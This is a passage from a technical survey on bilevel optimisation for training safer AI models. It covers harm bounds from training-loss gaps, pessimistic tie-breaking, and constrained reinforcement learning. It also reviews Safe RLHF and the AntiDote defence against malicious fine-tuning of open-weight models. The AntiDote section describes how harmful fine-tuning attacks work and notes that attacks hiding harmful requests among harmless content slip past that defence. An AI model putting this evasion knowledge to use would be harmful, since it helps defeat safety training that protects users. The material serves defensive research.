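The filter needs a starting model that is already close to optimal for the lower level. In the sin² example, the gradient penalty has its false solution at y = 2π/3. The filter also fails there, because R is positive but ∇R is zero, so no direction satisfies the inequality.

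The guarantee also applies to continuous movement with exact derivatives, whereas a computer takes finite steps. With a step size of η, each step can add an error of order η² to the lower-level gradient, while the filter removes a fraction αη of the existing error. The remaining error is therefore of order η/α. Minibatches add noise that the filter cannot distinguish from a real departure from the optimum.

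## When a nearly optimal lower level is not nearly safe

The penalty methods and safety filters above keep the lower-level gap small, so the trained model has almost the lowest possible training loss. A small gap limits harm only if the loss rises fast enough as the model moves away from the minimisers of that loss.

### How much harm a small gap allows

Let a number y between 0 and 1 describe the trained model, and let its harm also be y. If the training loss is ηy or μy²/2, with η and μ positive, only y = 0 minimises it, so a perfectly trained model is harmless. A model with a lower-level gap of δ can still have harm of up to δ/η under the first loss and √(2δ/μ) under the second, capped at 1 in both cases. If the loss is the same for every y, every model has a gap of zero, so the gap does not limit harm.

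| Training loss | Largest harm at gap δ | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | δ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01y | 100δ | 1 | 0.01 |
| y²/2 | √(2δ) | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.01y²/2 | √(200δ) | 1 | 0.14 |
| constant | no limit below 1 | 1 | 1 |

With η = δ = 0.01, training comes within 0.01 of the lowest loss, yet the model can be as harmful as possible. A flat loss also slows training. At a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes 10 steps to get from y = 1 to y = 0 when η is 1, and 1,000 steps when η is 0.01.

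Two language models can have almost the same training loss but differ greatly in safety. Suppose one fine-tuning example in 10,000 shows a refusal of a dangerous request, and a model that complies has a loss 3 higher on that example than one that refuses. If two models differ only in whether they refuse such requests, their average losses differ by 0.0003. A training run that ends within 0.001 of the lowest average loss could return either. Comparing losses on new data may not help, because a random sample of 10,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no dangerous request.

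Assumptions about how fast the loss rises are called *growth conditions*, and the penalty rates in the previous section relied on quadratic growth. Linear growth at the same rate for every x is called *uniformly weak sharp minima*. *On Stability in Optimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Royset, 2026) cites earlier work in which this condition makes a penalty on the lower-level gap exact at a finite weight. That weight can still be large. For example, it must be above 100 if the upper-level objective is −y and the training loss is 0.01y.

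More generally, suppose the loss rises by at least η per unit of distance from the nearest minimiser, and harm changes by at most L per unit of distance. A model whose loss is within δ of the minimum is then at most Lδ/η more harmful than the nearest minimiser. If the loss has several minimisers, the nearest one may itself be harmful, so even exact training would not guarantee safety.

### Who breaks the ties

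In the earlier example of a data mix, two models with different harm rates had the same lowest training loss. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, describe the two standard ways to define the designer's problem in such cases. With S(x) as the set of lower-level minimisers,

- the *optimistic* problem minimises over x the lowest F(x, y) for y in S(x);
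- the *pessimistic* problem minimises over x the highest F(x, y) for y in S(x).

The optimistic problem assigns the data mix the safer model's harm rate, 0.2 per cent, and the pessimistic problem assigns it the other model's, 4 per cent. A designer can also minimise a weighted average of the two rates, or use the training algorithm's actual response, as Saxena and Aggarwal do.

The choice can determine whether a best x exists at all. Stein and Zemkoho plot an example with

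F = x² − y² and G = −xy, for x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1.

As a safety example, let y be the share of dangerous requests that the trained model refuses. Let x be the balance of the fine-tuning data, which is positive when examples of refusal outnumber examples of compliance. The term x² is the penalty for unbalanced data, and −y² is the reward for refusals.

- If x is negative, the training loss is lowest at y = 0, so F = x².
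- If x is positive, the loss is lowest at y = 1, so F = x² − 1.
- If x is 0, every y has the same loss, and F can be anything from −1 to 0.

The optimistic solution is x = 0 with y = 1, where F is −1. In the pessimistic problem, F is 0 at x = 0. It is lower at small positive x, with F = −0.99 at x = 0.1 and F = −0.9999 at x = 0.01. These values approach −1 as x shrinks, but no x gives exactly −1, so the pessimistic problem has no solution.

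A designer who follows the optimistic solution will use perfectly balanced data and expect a model that refuses every dangerous request. The training loss does not favour that outcome, so the model might instead comply with every request.

Choosing x = 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0001, but it may not solve the problem, because the training loss then falls by only 0.01 as y goes from 0 to 1. A run with a gap of 0.01 can therefore still return a model that never refuses. The growth rate in this example is x, so no single positive rate holds for every positive x.

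The designer can allow for incomplete training by assuming the worst y whose gap is at most δ. For x above δ, that y is 1 − δ/x, and the cost is

x² − (1 − δ/x)².

With δ = 0.01, this bound is lowest at x ≈ 0.21, where the model refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests and F is at most −0.86. With δ = 0.0001, the best x is about 0.046 and F is at most −0.994. The data must therefore clearly favour refusal, and more strongly when training is less exact. For small δ, the guaranteed value is about 3δ^(2/3) worse than −1. Allowing for a gap also removes the jump at x = 0, so a best x exists.

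In another of Stein and Zemkoho's examples, the optimistic and pessimistic problems have opposite solutions. The designer chooses x to minimise y, and the learner may then choose any y between −x² and x², all with the same training loss. A pessimistic designer assumes the learner will choose the highest value, x², and so sets x = 0, which forces y to be 0. An optimistic designer assumes the learner will choose −x², which makes x = 0 the worst choice. If x can be at most 1, the optimistic designer sets x = 1 and expects y = −1, but the learner could choose y = +1.

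### Computing the pessimistic solution

The pessimistic problem has three stages. Training minimises G, an imagined opponent picks the minimiser with the highest F, and the designer chooses x to make that F as low as possible. Stein and Zemkoho replace the opponent's maximisation with its dual problem, which is a minimisation. The designer can then solve a single minimisation problem:

minimise F(x, y) − w[G(x, y) − G(x, z)] over x, y, z and w ≥ 0,

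subject to the derivative of this objective in y being zero. (Constraints on the learner add further multiplier terms.) Here z is a second copy of the model. When w is positive, minimising over z brings G(x, z) down to the lowest training loss, so the designer need not compute that value separately.

The result is exact under fairly strong conditions, which neural network training does not meet. F must be concave in y, the training loss and the learner's inequality constraints must be convex in y, and any equality constraints must be linear in y. A worst response must also exist for every x, and the set of minimisers must satisfy a weak regularity condition. When these conditions hold, the x in any global solution of the new problem is a global solution of the pessimistic problem, and every pessimistic solution corresponds to a solution of the new problem.

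If the original problem has no solution, the reformulated problem has none either. In the refusal example, the weight w must be at least 2/x when x is positive, so it is at least 20 at x = 0.1 and 200 at x = 0.01, and it tends to infinity as x approaches 0. Stein and Zemkoho show the same behaviour in a similar example, where the values of the reformulated problem get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

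Standard regularity conditions can hold for the new problem, including the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition, which the usual bilevel reformulations never satisfy. However, Stein and Zemkoho also prove that the second-order sufficient condition, a standard test for a strict local minimum, fails at every Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point. They therefore recommend algorithms that use only first derivatives.

Stein and Zemkoho tested the method on six small problems from the literature. It succeeded on all six, while two older reformulations succeeded on four and three. The solver was a search heuristic that cannot certify a global optimum. They suggest that pessimistic problems may be no harder than optimistic ones, but results on six small problems are little evidence for problems the size of a neural network.

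### Small errors in the lower level

A designer rarely knows the learner's loss and constraints exactly. Royset shows that tiny errors in them can move the optimistic solution a long way. In one example, y must be 0 or 1, x lies between 1 and 2, the training loss is −xy and the upper-level objective is (y − 1/2)x. Training returns y = 1 for every allowed x, so the designer's best choice is x = 1, with an objective of 1/2.

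Now suppose the designer's description of the learner wrongly includes the constraint y ≤ 0.999. This rules out y = 1, so the designer expects y = 0 and chooses x = 2, with a predicted objective of −1. The real learner still returns y = 1, and the objective is 1, twice the best achievable value. The constraint y ≤ 0.999999 would have the same effect.

Convexity does not prevent this. In Royset's second example, y ranges from −1 to 1, x ranges from 0 to 1, and the upper level minimises (y + 1/2)x. If the training loss is constant, every y is a minimiser, and the optimistic solution is x = 1 and y = −1, with an objective of −1/2. Adding y²/1000 to the loss makes y = 0 the only minimiser. The upper-level objective is then x/2, which has its minimum of 0 at x = 0. Developers often add a small term like this, called weight decay, to keep parameters from growing too large.

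Royset's remedy is to let the solution miss the learner's constraints and the lowest training loss by small amounts, but penalise each miss. The penalty weights increase as the designer's information improves, but more slowly than the errors shrink. In the first example, one choice of weights gives the correct x = 1 and y = 1 once the error in the constraint is 1/7 or less.

As the errors vanish, the limits of these solutions solve the exact optimistic problem. The theorem requires continuity, some control over the errors, and that the learner's problem be calm, the condition that also determines whether a finite penalty weight is exact. It does not require convexity or smoothness. Royset deliberately gives no rate of convergence, so the theorem does not bound the error for any particular accuracy of the designer's information.

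A stable solution to the optimistic problem can still be unsafe. In the weight-decay example, Royset's method recovers x = 1 because it treats the term y²/1000 as an error in the data. If the developer actually trains with that term, the learner returns y = 0 and the objective at x = 1 is +1/2 instead of −1/2. The pessimistic solution of the original problem is x = 0, which guarantees an objective of 0 with or without weight decay.

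### From a tolerance to a final error

The lower-level gap can also end up much larger than the tolerance that a developer sets. Bigi and Tomassini (2025), in *Approximation and exact penalization in simple bilevel variational problems*, study this effect when the lower level does not depend on the upper-level variable. Their lower level is a *variational inequality*, which asks for a point y in a given set such that

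T(y)·(z − y) ≥ 0 for every z in the set.

If T is the gradient of a convex loss, the solutions are the minimisers of that loss. Other choices of T describe equilibria among competing decision-makers.

Two gaps measure how far y is from solving this problem. The *Minty gap* is the largest value of T(z)·(y − z) over all z. It is convex, and so convenient as a constraint, but it can be hard to compute. The *Stampacchia gap* is the largest value of T(y)·(y − z) over all z, and is easier to compute. For a convex loss, the Stampacchia gap is never smaller than the ordinary lower-level gap.

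Bigi and Tomassini prove that if the Minty gap is at most ε, the Stampacchia gap is at most

2D√(Lε),

where D is the diameter of the set and L is the largest rate at which T changes. Their method needs a convex, closed and bounded set, a convex upper-level objective and a monotone T, which for a gradient means that the loss is convex. The bound also assumes that ε is at most D²L.

Combining this bound with a growth condition gives a bound on harm. For the loss y²/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, both D and L are 1. With ε = 0.0001, the Stampacchia gap is at most 0.02, and the quadratic growth formula then limits harm to √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. But the Minty gap here is y²/4, so y can be at most 0.02, and combining the two worst-case bounds overstates the possible harm tenfold.

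In experiments on randomly generated problems, the average Stampacchia gap was also well below the bound. It was at most about 12 per cent of the bound when the set was a cube or a sphere, and 31 per cent when it was a simplex (points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to at most 1). But the average gap was often far above the tolerance. In one group of 50-dimensional problems on the cube, the tolerance was 0.01, the average gap was 0.67 and the bound was 6.3.

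On the simplex, the average gap shrank roughly with the square root of ε, as the bound does. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.001 reduced the gap from 3.9 to 0.10, a factor of 38, while the bound fell by a factor of 32. On the sphere, the same change reduced the gap about a thousandfold, in proportion to ε. A developer therefore cannot infer the final gap from the tolerance ε alone and should measure it.

### When the lower level is an attacker

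Some bilevel problems use the lower level to represent an attacker. A company that publishes a model's weights might want the model to stay safe even after someone fine-tunes it for harmful purposes. Let H(x, a) be the harm after attack a on a model with parameters x. The company's problem is to

minimise over x the highest H(x, a) over all attacks a.

If the simulated attack falls short of the strongest one by δ, the true worst-case harm is exactly δ higher than the simulated harm. This holds without a growth condition because the attacker's objective is the harm itself. Stopping a simulated attack early can only understate the worst case, whereas stopping an ordinary training run early can make a model more or less harmful.

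Training against a weak attacker can also favour defences that only slow attacks down. Suppose each step of an attack raises harm by 0.05(1 − x), up to a maximum of 1, where x is the strength of the defence. If the developer simulates 10 steps, the simulated harm is 0.5 with no defence (x = 0) and 0.05 with x = 0.9. An attacker who continues for 200 steps still causes the maximum harm, which takes 20 steps against the undefended model. Slowing attacks tenfold may be worthwhile, but it does not lower the worst-case harm.

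To guarantee safety, the developer needs an upper bound on H over all attacks, but running an attack gives only a lower bound. When the attacker maximises a concave function over a convex set, a dual value can provide the upper bound. Fine-tuning a neural network does not have this structure, so the developer cannot calculate δ.

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) starts from this worst-case formulation and adds a limit on how much general ability the model may lose. In the formal problem, the attacker has full access to the weights and no fixed algorithm or budget. Solving it exactly would require a complete malicious fine-tuning run for every update of the defended model. The paper notes that earlier methods approximate these runs, which gives biased gradients and may understate the threat.

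AntiDote replaces the fine-tuning run with an *adversarial hypernetwork*, a smaller neural network whose output is a set of changes to the defended model's weights. It bases these changes on the model's internal activations as the model processes a harmful request. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the defended model fixed and train the hypernetwork to make harmful answers more likely than safe ones.
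2. Hold the hypernetwork fixed and train the model to favour safe answers even with the malicious changes in place. A separate loss, computed without those changes, preserves the model's usefulness.

This makes the attack easy to compute and differentiable, but not necessarily the strongest possible. The hypernetwork can produce only certain low-rank weight changes (representation error), and its training may be incomplete (optimisation error). Either error can make the defended model look safer than it is.

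Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on data that was 20 per cent harmful, then measured the percentage of outputs that a classifier judged unsafe. The average across models was 7.4 per cent for AntiDote, 9.6 for Booster (the best of the other defences), 29.0 for TAR (an earlier tamper-resistance method), and 38.6 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. AntiDote also had the highest task accuracy on nearly all the models, so its lower harm rate did not come from a general loss of ability.

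AntiDote did not outperform Booster in every case. On one of the ten models, Booster had a lower rate of unsafe outputs (9.6 against 9.8 per cent). In a separate test, with models fine-tuned on four standard benchmarks, AntiDote had the lowest average rate, at 6.3 per cent against 7.3 for Booster. On the mathematics benchmark, however, AntiDote's rate was higher than Booster's, at 8.8 per cent against 6.5.

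Sanyal and colleagues also tried 52 specific attacks. AntiDote kept the harm rate low against most of them, but Booster and TAR did slightly better against some that hide a harmful request among harmless content. They explain that these attacks leave the model's internal activations looking normal, and the hypernetwork learned to work from unusual activations. One would expect this if the simulated attacker covers only part of the range of real attacks.

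These results are good evidence that AntiDote makes the tested attacks less effective, but they come from the method's developers. The classifier that judged the outputs and part of the safety training data also come from the same project, so both may miss the same kinds of harm. The measured rates do not bound the worst case in the formal problem, where the attacker may fine-tune for longer or with a larger share of harmful data.

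## Reinforcement learning with a constrained lower level: a complete error bound

Most of the bounds so far cover one or two kinds of error. Saxena and Aggarwal track the errors through their entire bilevel problem with a safety budget, from noisy samples in the learner's training to the designer's final choice of reward and cost model.

Besides reward design and constraint inference, the paper describes an application to human feedback. The designer fits the reward model and the cost model to people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better and which is safer. Both behaviours come from the policy trained under those models, so the problem is PARL with a safety budget.

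### Why the exact solution has no useful gradient

Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a slow one, and its budget allows the fast route in at most half of all episodes. Let x, between −1 and 1, be the designer's bonus for the fast route. The exact solution never uses the fast route when x is negative, uses it in half of episodes when x is positive, and can use it in any share up to a half when x = 0. The slope of this share with respect to x is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where the share jumps. A designer who wants the robot to use the fast route and starts at x = −0.3 therefore gets no signal that raising x would help.

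An entropy term removes the jump but leaves a kink. With weight τ = 0.1 and no budget, the robot would use the fast route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10x)). With the budget, the probability is the smaller of this value and 1/2, so its slope at x = 0 is 2.5 from the left and 0 from the right. In larger problems, kinks can appear wherever a constraint starts or stops limiting the policy. Saxena and Aggarwal note that the constrained solution may be neither unique nor stable as the designer's variables change, so implicit differentiation is unsafe. Differentiating through the training run is also awkward, because each update clips the multiplier between zero and a maximum.

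They therefore define the designer's objective by what a fixed training algorithm returns. Let Z be the complete record of a training run, y(Z) the policy it produces, and G the designer's loss. The designer minimises

Φ(x) = E[G(x, y(Z))],

where x now stands for all the parameters of the reward and cost models, and the average is over training runs at x.

### Rewards as coin flips

A small change in the reward normally changes every later step of training, which makes Φ hard to differentiate. The algorithm avoids this by replacing each reward with the result of a biased coin flip. For a reward r between −R and R, the coin comes up heads with probability 1/2 + r/(4R), and the learner receives 2R for heads and −2R for tails. With R = 1 and r = 0.5, heads has probability 0.625, so the learner receives 2 × (0.625 − 0.375) = 0.5 on average, which is the true reward. The algorithm encodes costs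 in the same way.

Once the record of flips is fixed, so is the final policy. The designer's variables affect the policy only through the probabilities of the flips, and the gradient is therefore

∇Φ(x) = E[∇ₓG + G × score],

where the *score* is the derivative of the logarithm of the record's probability. A flip for reward r adds r′/(2R + r) to the score if it is heads and −r′/(2R − r) if it is tails, where r′ is the derivative of r with respect to x.

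For the robot, take R = 1 and a training run with a single flip, whose reward is the bonus x. After heads, the robot uses the fast route half the time, and after tails it never does. If G is minus the share of episodes on the fast route, then Φ(x) = −(1/2)(1/2 + x/4), which has slope −1/8. The score method gives the same slope. Heads has probability (2 + x)/4 and contributes −(1/2)/(2 + x), and tails contributes nothing, so the average is −1/8. At x = −0.3, the designer now learns that a larger bonus helps.

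The score is zero on average, so the algorithm can subtract a constant from G without biasing the gradient. It uses the value of G at the untrained policy as the constant and estimates the difference from noisy gradients of G at random points on the line between the untrained and trained parameters, so it never needs the value of G.

The encoding adds a lot of noise. If a policy has a true cost of zero at each of ten steps and costs can range from −1 to 1, the learner receives ten independent values, each 2 or −2 with equal probability. Their total has a mean of zero but a standard deviation of 6.3.

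### One training run

The learner's algorithm is a primal-dual method with *natural policy gradient* steps. An ordinary gradient step can change behaviour greatly in one direction of parameter space and barely at all in another. The natural gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities. Each of the K rounds has three steps:

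1. Estimate the natural gradient of the Lagrangian with N steps of stochastic gradient descent on a regression problem. The regression predicts each action's advantage from the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities.
2. Move the policy's parameters in the estimated direction.
3. Estimate the policy's cost from new episodes and update the multiplier, keeping it between 0 and a fixed maximum, λ_max.

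The run returns the policy from one round chosen at random. The designer uses that policy's score to update x, then starts a new run. After the last update, the algorithm picks one of the designer's past settings at random, trains a new policy under it, and returns the setting and the policy.

The regression needs a simulator that can return to a state the policy has reached and continue from it more than once. That is easy in software but rarely possible with a physical robot.

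### A violation that training cannot remove

Saxena and Aggarwal prove that the policy from a run of K rounds satisfies

expected violation ≤ C_sl·√ε_bias + C_c/√K.

The expected loss of reward is at most √ε_bias + C_r/√K. The constants C_c and C_r depend on the problem but not on K. The term with √K covers both optimisation and estimation error because every round uses new samples.

The other term is representation error. In step 1, the regression can only combine the derivatives that the policy class provides, and their combinations may not fit the advantages exactly. The constant ε_bias bounds the mean squared misfit, measured in the states an optimal policy visits. It concerns the features available for improving the policy, unlike the ν of supervised learning.

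The proof of the violation bound has three steps:

1. Over the K rounds, the policies' average Lagrangian value falls short of an optimal policy's by at most √ε_bias plus a term of order 1/√K.
2. The multiplier updates turn this into a bound of the same form on the average of *reward loss + λ_max × violation*.
3. By the earlier argument for a linear penalty, with λ_max as the weight, the violation is at most this bound divided by λ_max − λ*, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The algorithm sets λ_max to at least 2λ*, so the violation is at most 2/λ_max times the bound.

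The constant C_sl is therefore 2/λ_max.

If ε_bias = 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and a term of 0.1·C_sl remains in the bound on violation however long training lasts. With C_sl and C_c both equal to 1, the bound is 0.2 after 100 rounds, 0.11 after 10,000 and 0.101 after a million. Halving the 0.1·C_sl term requires a policy class whose ε_bias is a quarter as large.

A larger λ_max seems to offer an easier way out, since C_sl shrinks as λ_max grows. But the regression has to fit the reward advantage and λ times the cost advantage together, for every λ up to λ_max. If the root-mean-square misfits are at most e_r for reward and e_c for cost, then √ε_bias can be as large as e_r + λ_max·e_c, and the floor as large as

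2e_r/λ_max + 2e_c.

With both misfits at 0.01, raising λ_max from 40 to 400 lowers the floor only from 0.0205 to 0.02005. Saxena and Aggarwal also warn against relying on 2/λ_max to suppress the floor.

### Where the samples go

Let δ be the accuracy of the lower level, apart from the floor, and let ε be the permitted average squared gradient of Φ. The algorithm needs

on the order of δ⁻⁶ε⁻²

steps in the environment, ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent 6 comes from the length of a training run, which enters three times.

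The error after K rounds is of order 1/√K, so a run needs about δ⁻² rounds to reach accuracy δ. The N regression steps per round add only a logarithmic factor. The designer needs one such run for every update of x.

The score adds up one term per flip. These terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the mean square of their sum grows in proportion to the number of flips. At r = 0, with R = 1 and r′ = 1, each term is ±1/2, so 1,000 flips give a mean square of 250. The noise in the designer's gradient is therefore of order δ⁻².

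*The curvature of the designer's objective.* Suppose the robot now uses the fast route half the time if most of n flips are heads, and never otherwise. As x passes zero, the chance of a majority of heads rises at a rate of about 2 per unit of x for n = 100 and about 20 for n = 10,000. Longer training brings the response closer to the jump in the exact solution. The largest curvature grows in proportion to n, so the designer must take smaller steps. Saxena and Aggarwal's general bound on the curvature also grows in proportion to n, which adds the last factor of δ⁻².

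The number of designer updates is proportional to curvature × noise/ε², or δ⁻⁴ε⁻². Each run takes a number of samples proportional to δ⁻², so the total is proportional to δ⁻⁶ε⁻². Halving δ therefore takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples, and halving both tolerances takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many. With δ = ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10⁸ samples, which a simulator generating a million per second would produce in under two minutes. With both at 0.01, it gives 10¹⁶, which would take the same simulator about 300 years.

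The floor makes very accurate training a poor use of samples. In the example with ε_bias = 0.01 and both constants equal to 1, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a million times as many samples but lowers the bound on violation only from 0.2 to 0.11.

The omitted constants can be large too. Episodes have an average length of 1/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. This length is also part of the run length, so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples by at least 1,000. In the human-feedback application, when training runs are long, the paper's constants imply that doubling the length of the behaviours people compare multiplies the number of designer updates by about 64.

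All these figures are upper bounds for this algorithm. Saxena and Aggarwal point out that δ⁻⁶ is not a lower bound, and that a better method could remove a factor through more efficient runs, a smoother objective or a less noisy gradient.

### What the guarantee allows

The designer's result is near-stationary on average, but it can still be a poor design. One architecture in the paper passes each of the designer's parameters through tanh to keep rewards and their derivatives bounded. The slope of tanh at x = 3 is about 0.01, so if Φ changes at rate 1 with the bounded parameter, its gradient in x is about 0.01 and the squared gradient is about 0.0001. That easily meets a tolerance of ε = 0.01, even though a different reward could be much better.

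The bound on violation also holds only on average over complete training runs. Violation is negative when a policy stays below its budget, so safe runs can offset unsafe ones. If violation ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0.01, up to 50.5 per cent of runs could return a policy that exceeds the budget by 1. A developer who deploys the policy from one run would have to test it on new episodes to find out whether it exceeds the budget.

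The returned policy is drawn at random from the run's K rounds, so the bound also covers the average violation of the policies tried during training. The policy in any single round may exceed the budget by much more than this bound. The theorem measures violation with the designer's cost model. In the human-feedback application, the final cost model need only be a near-stationary fit to people's judgements, and the bound does not cover harms that the model misses.

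### A margin for every cost model

The designer keeps changing the cost model, so Saxena and Aggarwal require a Slater margin of at least s under every cost model the designer could try.

They guarantee this by making the cost a fixed base plus an adjustable part of at most d per step. If some policy stays s + d/(1 − β) below the budget under the base cost, it keeps a margin of at least s however the designer sets the adjustable part. With d = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the extra margin required is 5. A smaller d reduces this requirement, but the cost model may then be too inflexible to represent the true harm.

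For a chat assistant, the safe policy might be to refuse every request. But if the cost model can also learn to count refusing to answer an urgent medical question as harm, refusing everything is no longer safe under every cost model, and perhaps no policy is safe under all of them.

The developer also needs a lower bound on s to set λ_max, which must be at least 4R/((1 − β)s). With R = 1 and β = 0.9, this minimum is 40 for s = 1 and 4,000 for s = 0.01. A developer who overestimates s may set λ_max too low for the proof to hold.

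### A policy with no redundant parameters

The *Fisher non-degeneracy* assumption requires that, at every parameter value, any small change in the parameters changes the action probabilities by at least a minimum amount, set by a constant μ_F.

Common policy classes do not meet this condition. A softmax policy gives each action a number and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. Adding 1 to all the numbers in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the Fisher matrix is singular. Many neural networks have a similar redundancy. In the earlier network that computes w₁w₂x, for example, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output the same.

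The softmax policy still fails the condition after the redundancy is removed. With two actions and one parameter, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one action. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.001. No positive μ_F is a lower bound on the Fisher information for all parameters, and the condition fails precisely where a policy almost never takes a dangerous action.

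A small μ_F also makes training slow. With the permitted step sizes, the number of regression steps per round grows as 1/μ_F², so dividing μ_F by 10 multiplies it by about 100. The total number of samples grows as the cube of the number of steps per round, so it increases about a millionfold.

This assumption also conflicts with keeping ε_bias small. A complete softmax table has ε_bias = 0 but a singular Fisher matrix. Saxena and Aggarwal prove that all the assumptions can hold together by constructing a policy class based on sines and cosines, whose policies ignore the state. But the ε_bias they prove for this class is so large that, at β = 0.9, the floor in the violation bound is more than 120 times the largest possible violation, so the construction gives no example in which the bound is informative.

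### Bilevel reinforcement learning without a budget

If the learner has no cost constraint, the known bounds are much smaller. PARL and a penalty method by Shen, Yang and Chen need on the order of 1/ε designer updates, but neither has a sample bound. In *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave a sample bound of order ε⁻³, which they describe as the first for parametrised policies.

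Gaur and colleagues' exponent comes from using a penalty to approximate the designer's gradient. If σ is the size of the approximation error, the squared error has terms of order σ² and 1/(σ²B), where B is the number of samples per update. Keeping both terms below ε requires σ² of order ε and B of order ε⁻². With 1/ε updates, the total number of samples is of order ε⁻³. They also assume that the designer's objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which makes every stationary point optimal.

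*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) removes both the penalty and that assumption. With an entropy term of weight τ, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the expected future reward after that action. This *Boltzmann policy* can be differentiated directly, without inverting a matrix of second derivatives. The algorithm estimates the derivative of Q by treating the gradient of the reward as a reward. Because there is no σ to balance, B falls to order 1/ε and the total to order ε⁻².

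If the policy class is too limited to contain the Boltzmann policy, the designer's gradient in this method also has an error that more samples do not reduce. This error is of order ε_kl + ε_fd, where ε_kl measures the mismatch between the log-probabilities of the Boltzmann policy and its approximation in the class, and ε_fd measures the mismatch between the derivatives of those log-probabilities.

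A cost budget would complicate the Boltzmann formula, because Q would have to include the cost multiplied by λ*, which depends on x. In the robot example with the entropy term, λ* is 0 when x is negative and equal to x when x is positive, so it has a kink at x = 0.

An entropy term also changes the problem the learner solves. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reduce the term's weight towards zero during training, so that the result applies to the original problem. The regularised policies then approach the most random of the optimal policies, which determines how ties are broken. If a fast but dangerous route and a slow one have equal reward, the robot will use each half the time. The bound rises from ε⁻³ with a fixed entropy weight to ε⁻¹⁰ with a vanishing one.

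Their algorithm updates the designer's variables and the policy in a single loop, and its guarantee keeps improving as it runs. Nested methods fix the length of each inner run in advance for a chosen accuracy, and running them longer does not improve the guarantee. Saxena and Aggarwal's constrained method has this limitation too, because K and the step sizes depend on δ and ε.

The table compares the sample bounds without constants or logarithms. For the constrained method, it sets δ = ε.

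| Method | Learner's problem | Samples | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | entropy term, no budget | ε⁻² | 100 | 10⁴ | error from a limited policy class |
| Gaur and colleagues | entropy term, no budget | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | designer's objective has no bad stationary points |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy weight | entropy term, no budget | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | finite states and actions |
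| The same, vanishing weight | original reward, no budget | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | finite states and actions |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | cost budget | ε⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | uniform Slater margin, Fisher condition |

In every row, ε refers to a squared gradient, but the gradients belong to different objectives. Zeng and colleagues' last bound concerns the response of a perfectly trained policy, whereas Saxena and Aggarwal's concerns the average result of a finite training run. The difference between ε⁻² and ε⁻⁸ therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a safety budget. Part of it comes from the score method, which would be noisy even without a budget.

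An earlier version of Saxena and Aggarwal's paper, titled *Sample Complexity Analysis for Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, used penalties and reported ε⁻⁴ for the constrained problem. The paper bounds how far a solution of the penalised problem can be from the best value of a slightly relaxed bilevel problem. This bound is at least 2F_max for every choice of penalty weights, where F_max is the largest absolute value of the designer's objective. Two values of the objective can never differ by more than 2F_max, so the bound does not exclude any design, which makes the ε⁻⁴ figure less useful than it looks.

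Experiments have not shown how pessimistic these rates are. Zeng and colleagues tested their method on a grid world in which the designer chooses the position of a goal, and on fine-tuning a small language model to write happy tweets. It found substantially better solutions than comparable methods, and a fixed entropy weight generally gave worse solutions to the original problem. Neither task had a safety budget. Saxena and Aggarwal report no experiments with their constrained algorithm, so, unlike for CPO, there are no measured violations to compare with its bound.

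## Language models trained under a learned safety cost

In most robot simulations, a programmer writes the safety cost, such as one unit per collision. Nobody can write a formula for how harmful a paragraph of text is, so developers of language models train a *cost model* to predict people's judgements of harm and apply the limit to its scores. The earlier bounds therefore cover only the score. The real harm also depends on the specification error, which can grow while the language model trains.

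### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, presented what they believed was the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. Their method has three parts:

1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns the harm rankings and the safety labels together. A cost C above zero means "harmful", and the predicted probability of a harmful label is e^C/(1 + e^C).
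3. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward while a multiplier holds the average cost to a limit. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model discourages large changes.

Responses are easier to rank for helpfulness and harmlessness separately than together. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of safety judgements, but only 62 per cent when they had to give one overall preference.

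*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, writes out the multiplier update as

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where J is the current violation and α a step size. This keeps λ positive, but a small λ recovers slowly. With α = 0.1 and a steady violation of 1, λ needs about 990 updates to rise from 0.01 to 1, and then only six more to pass 2. A model that stays safe for a long time can therefore become unsafe well before the multiplier responds.

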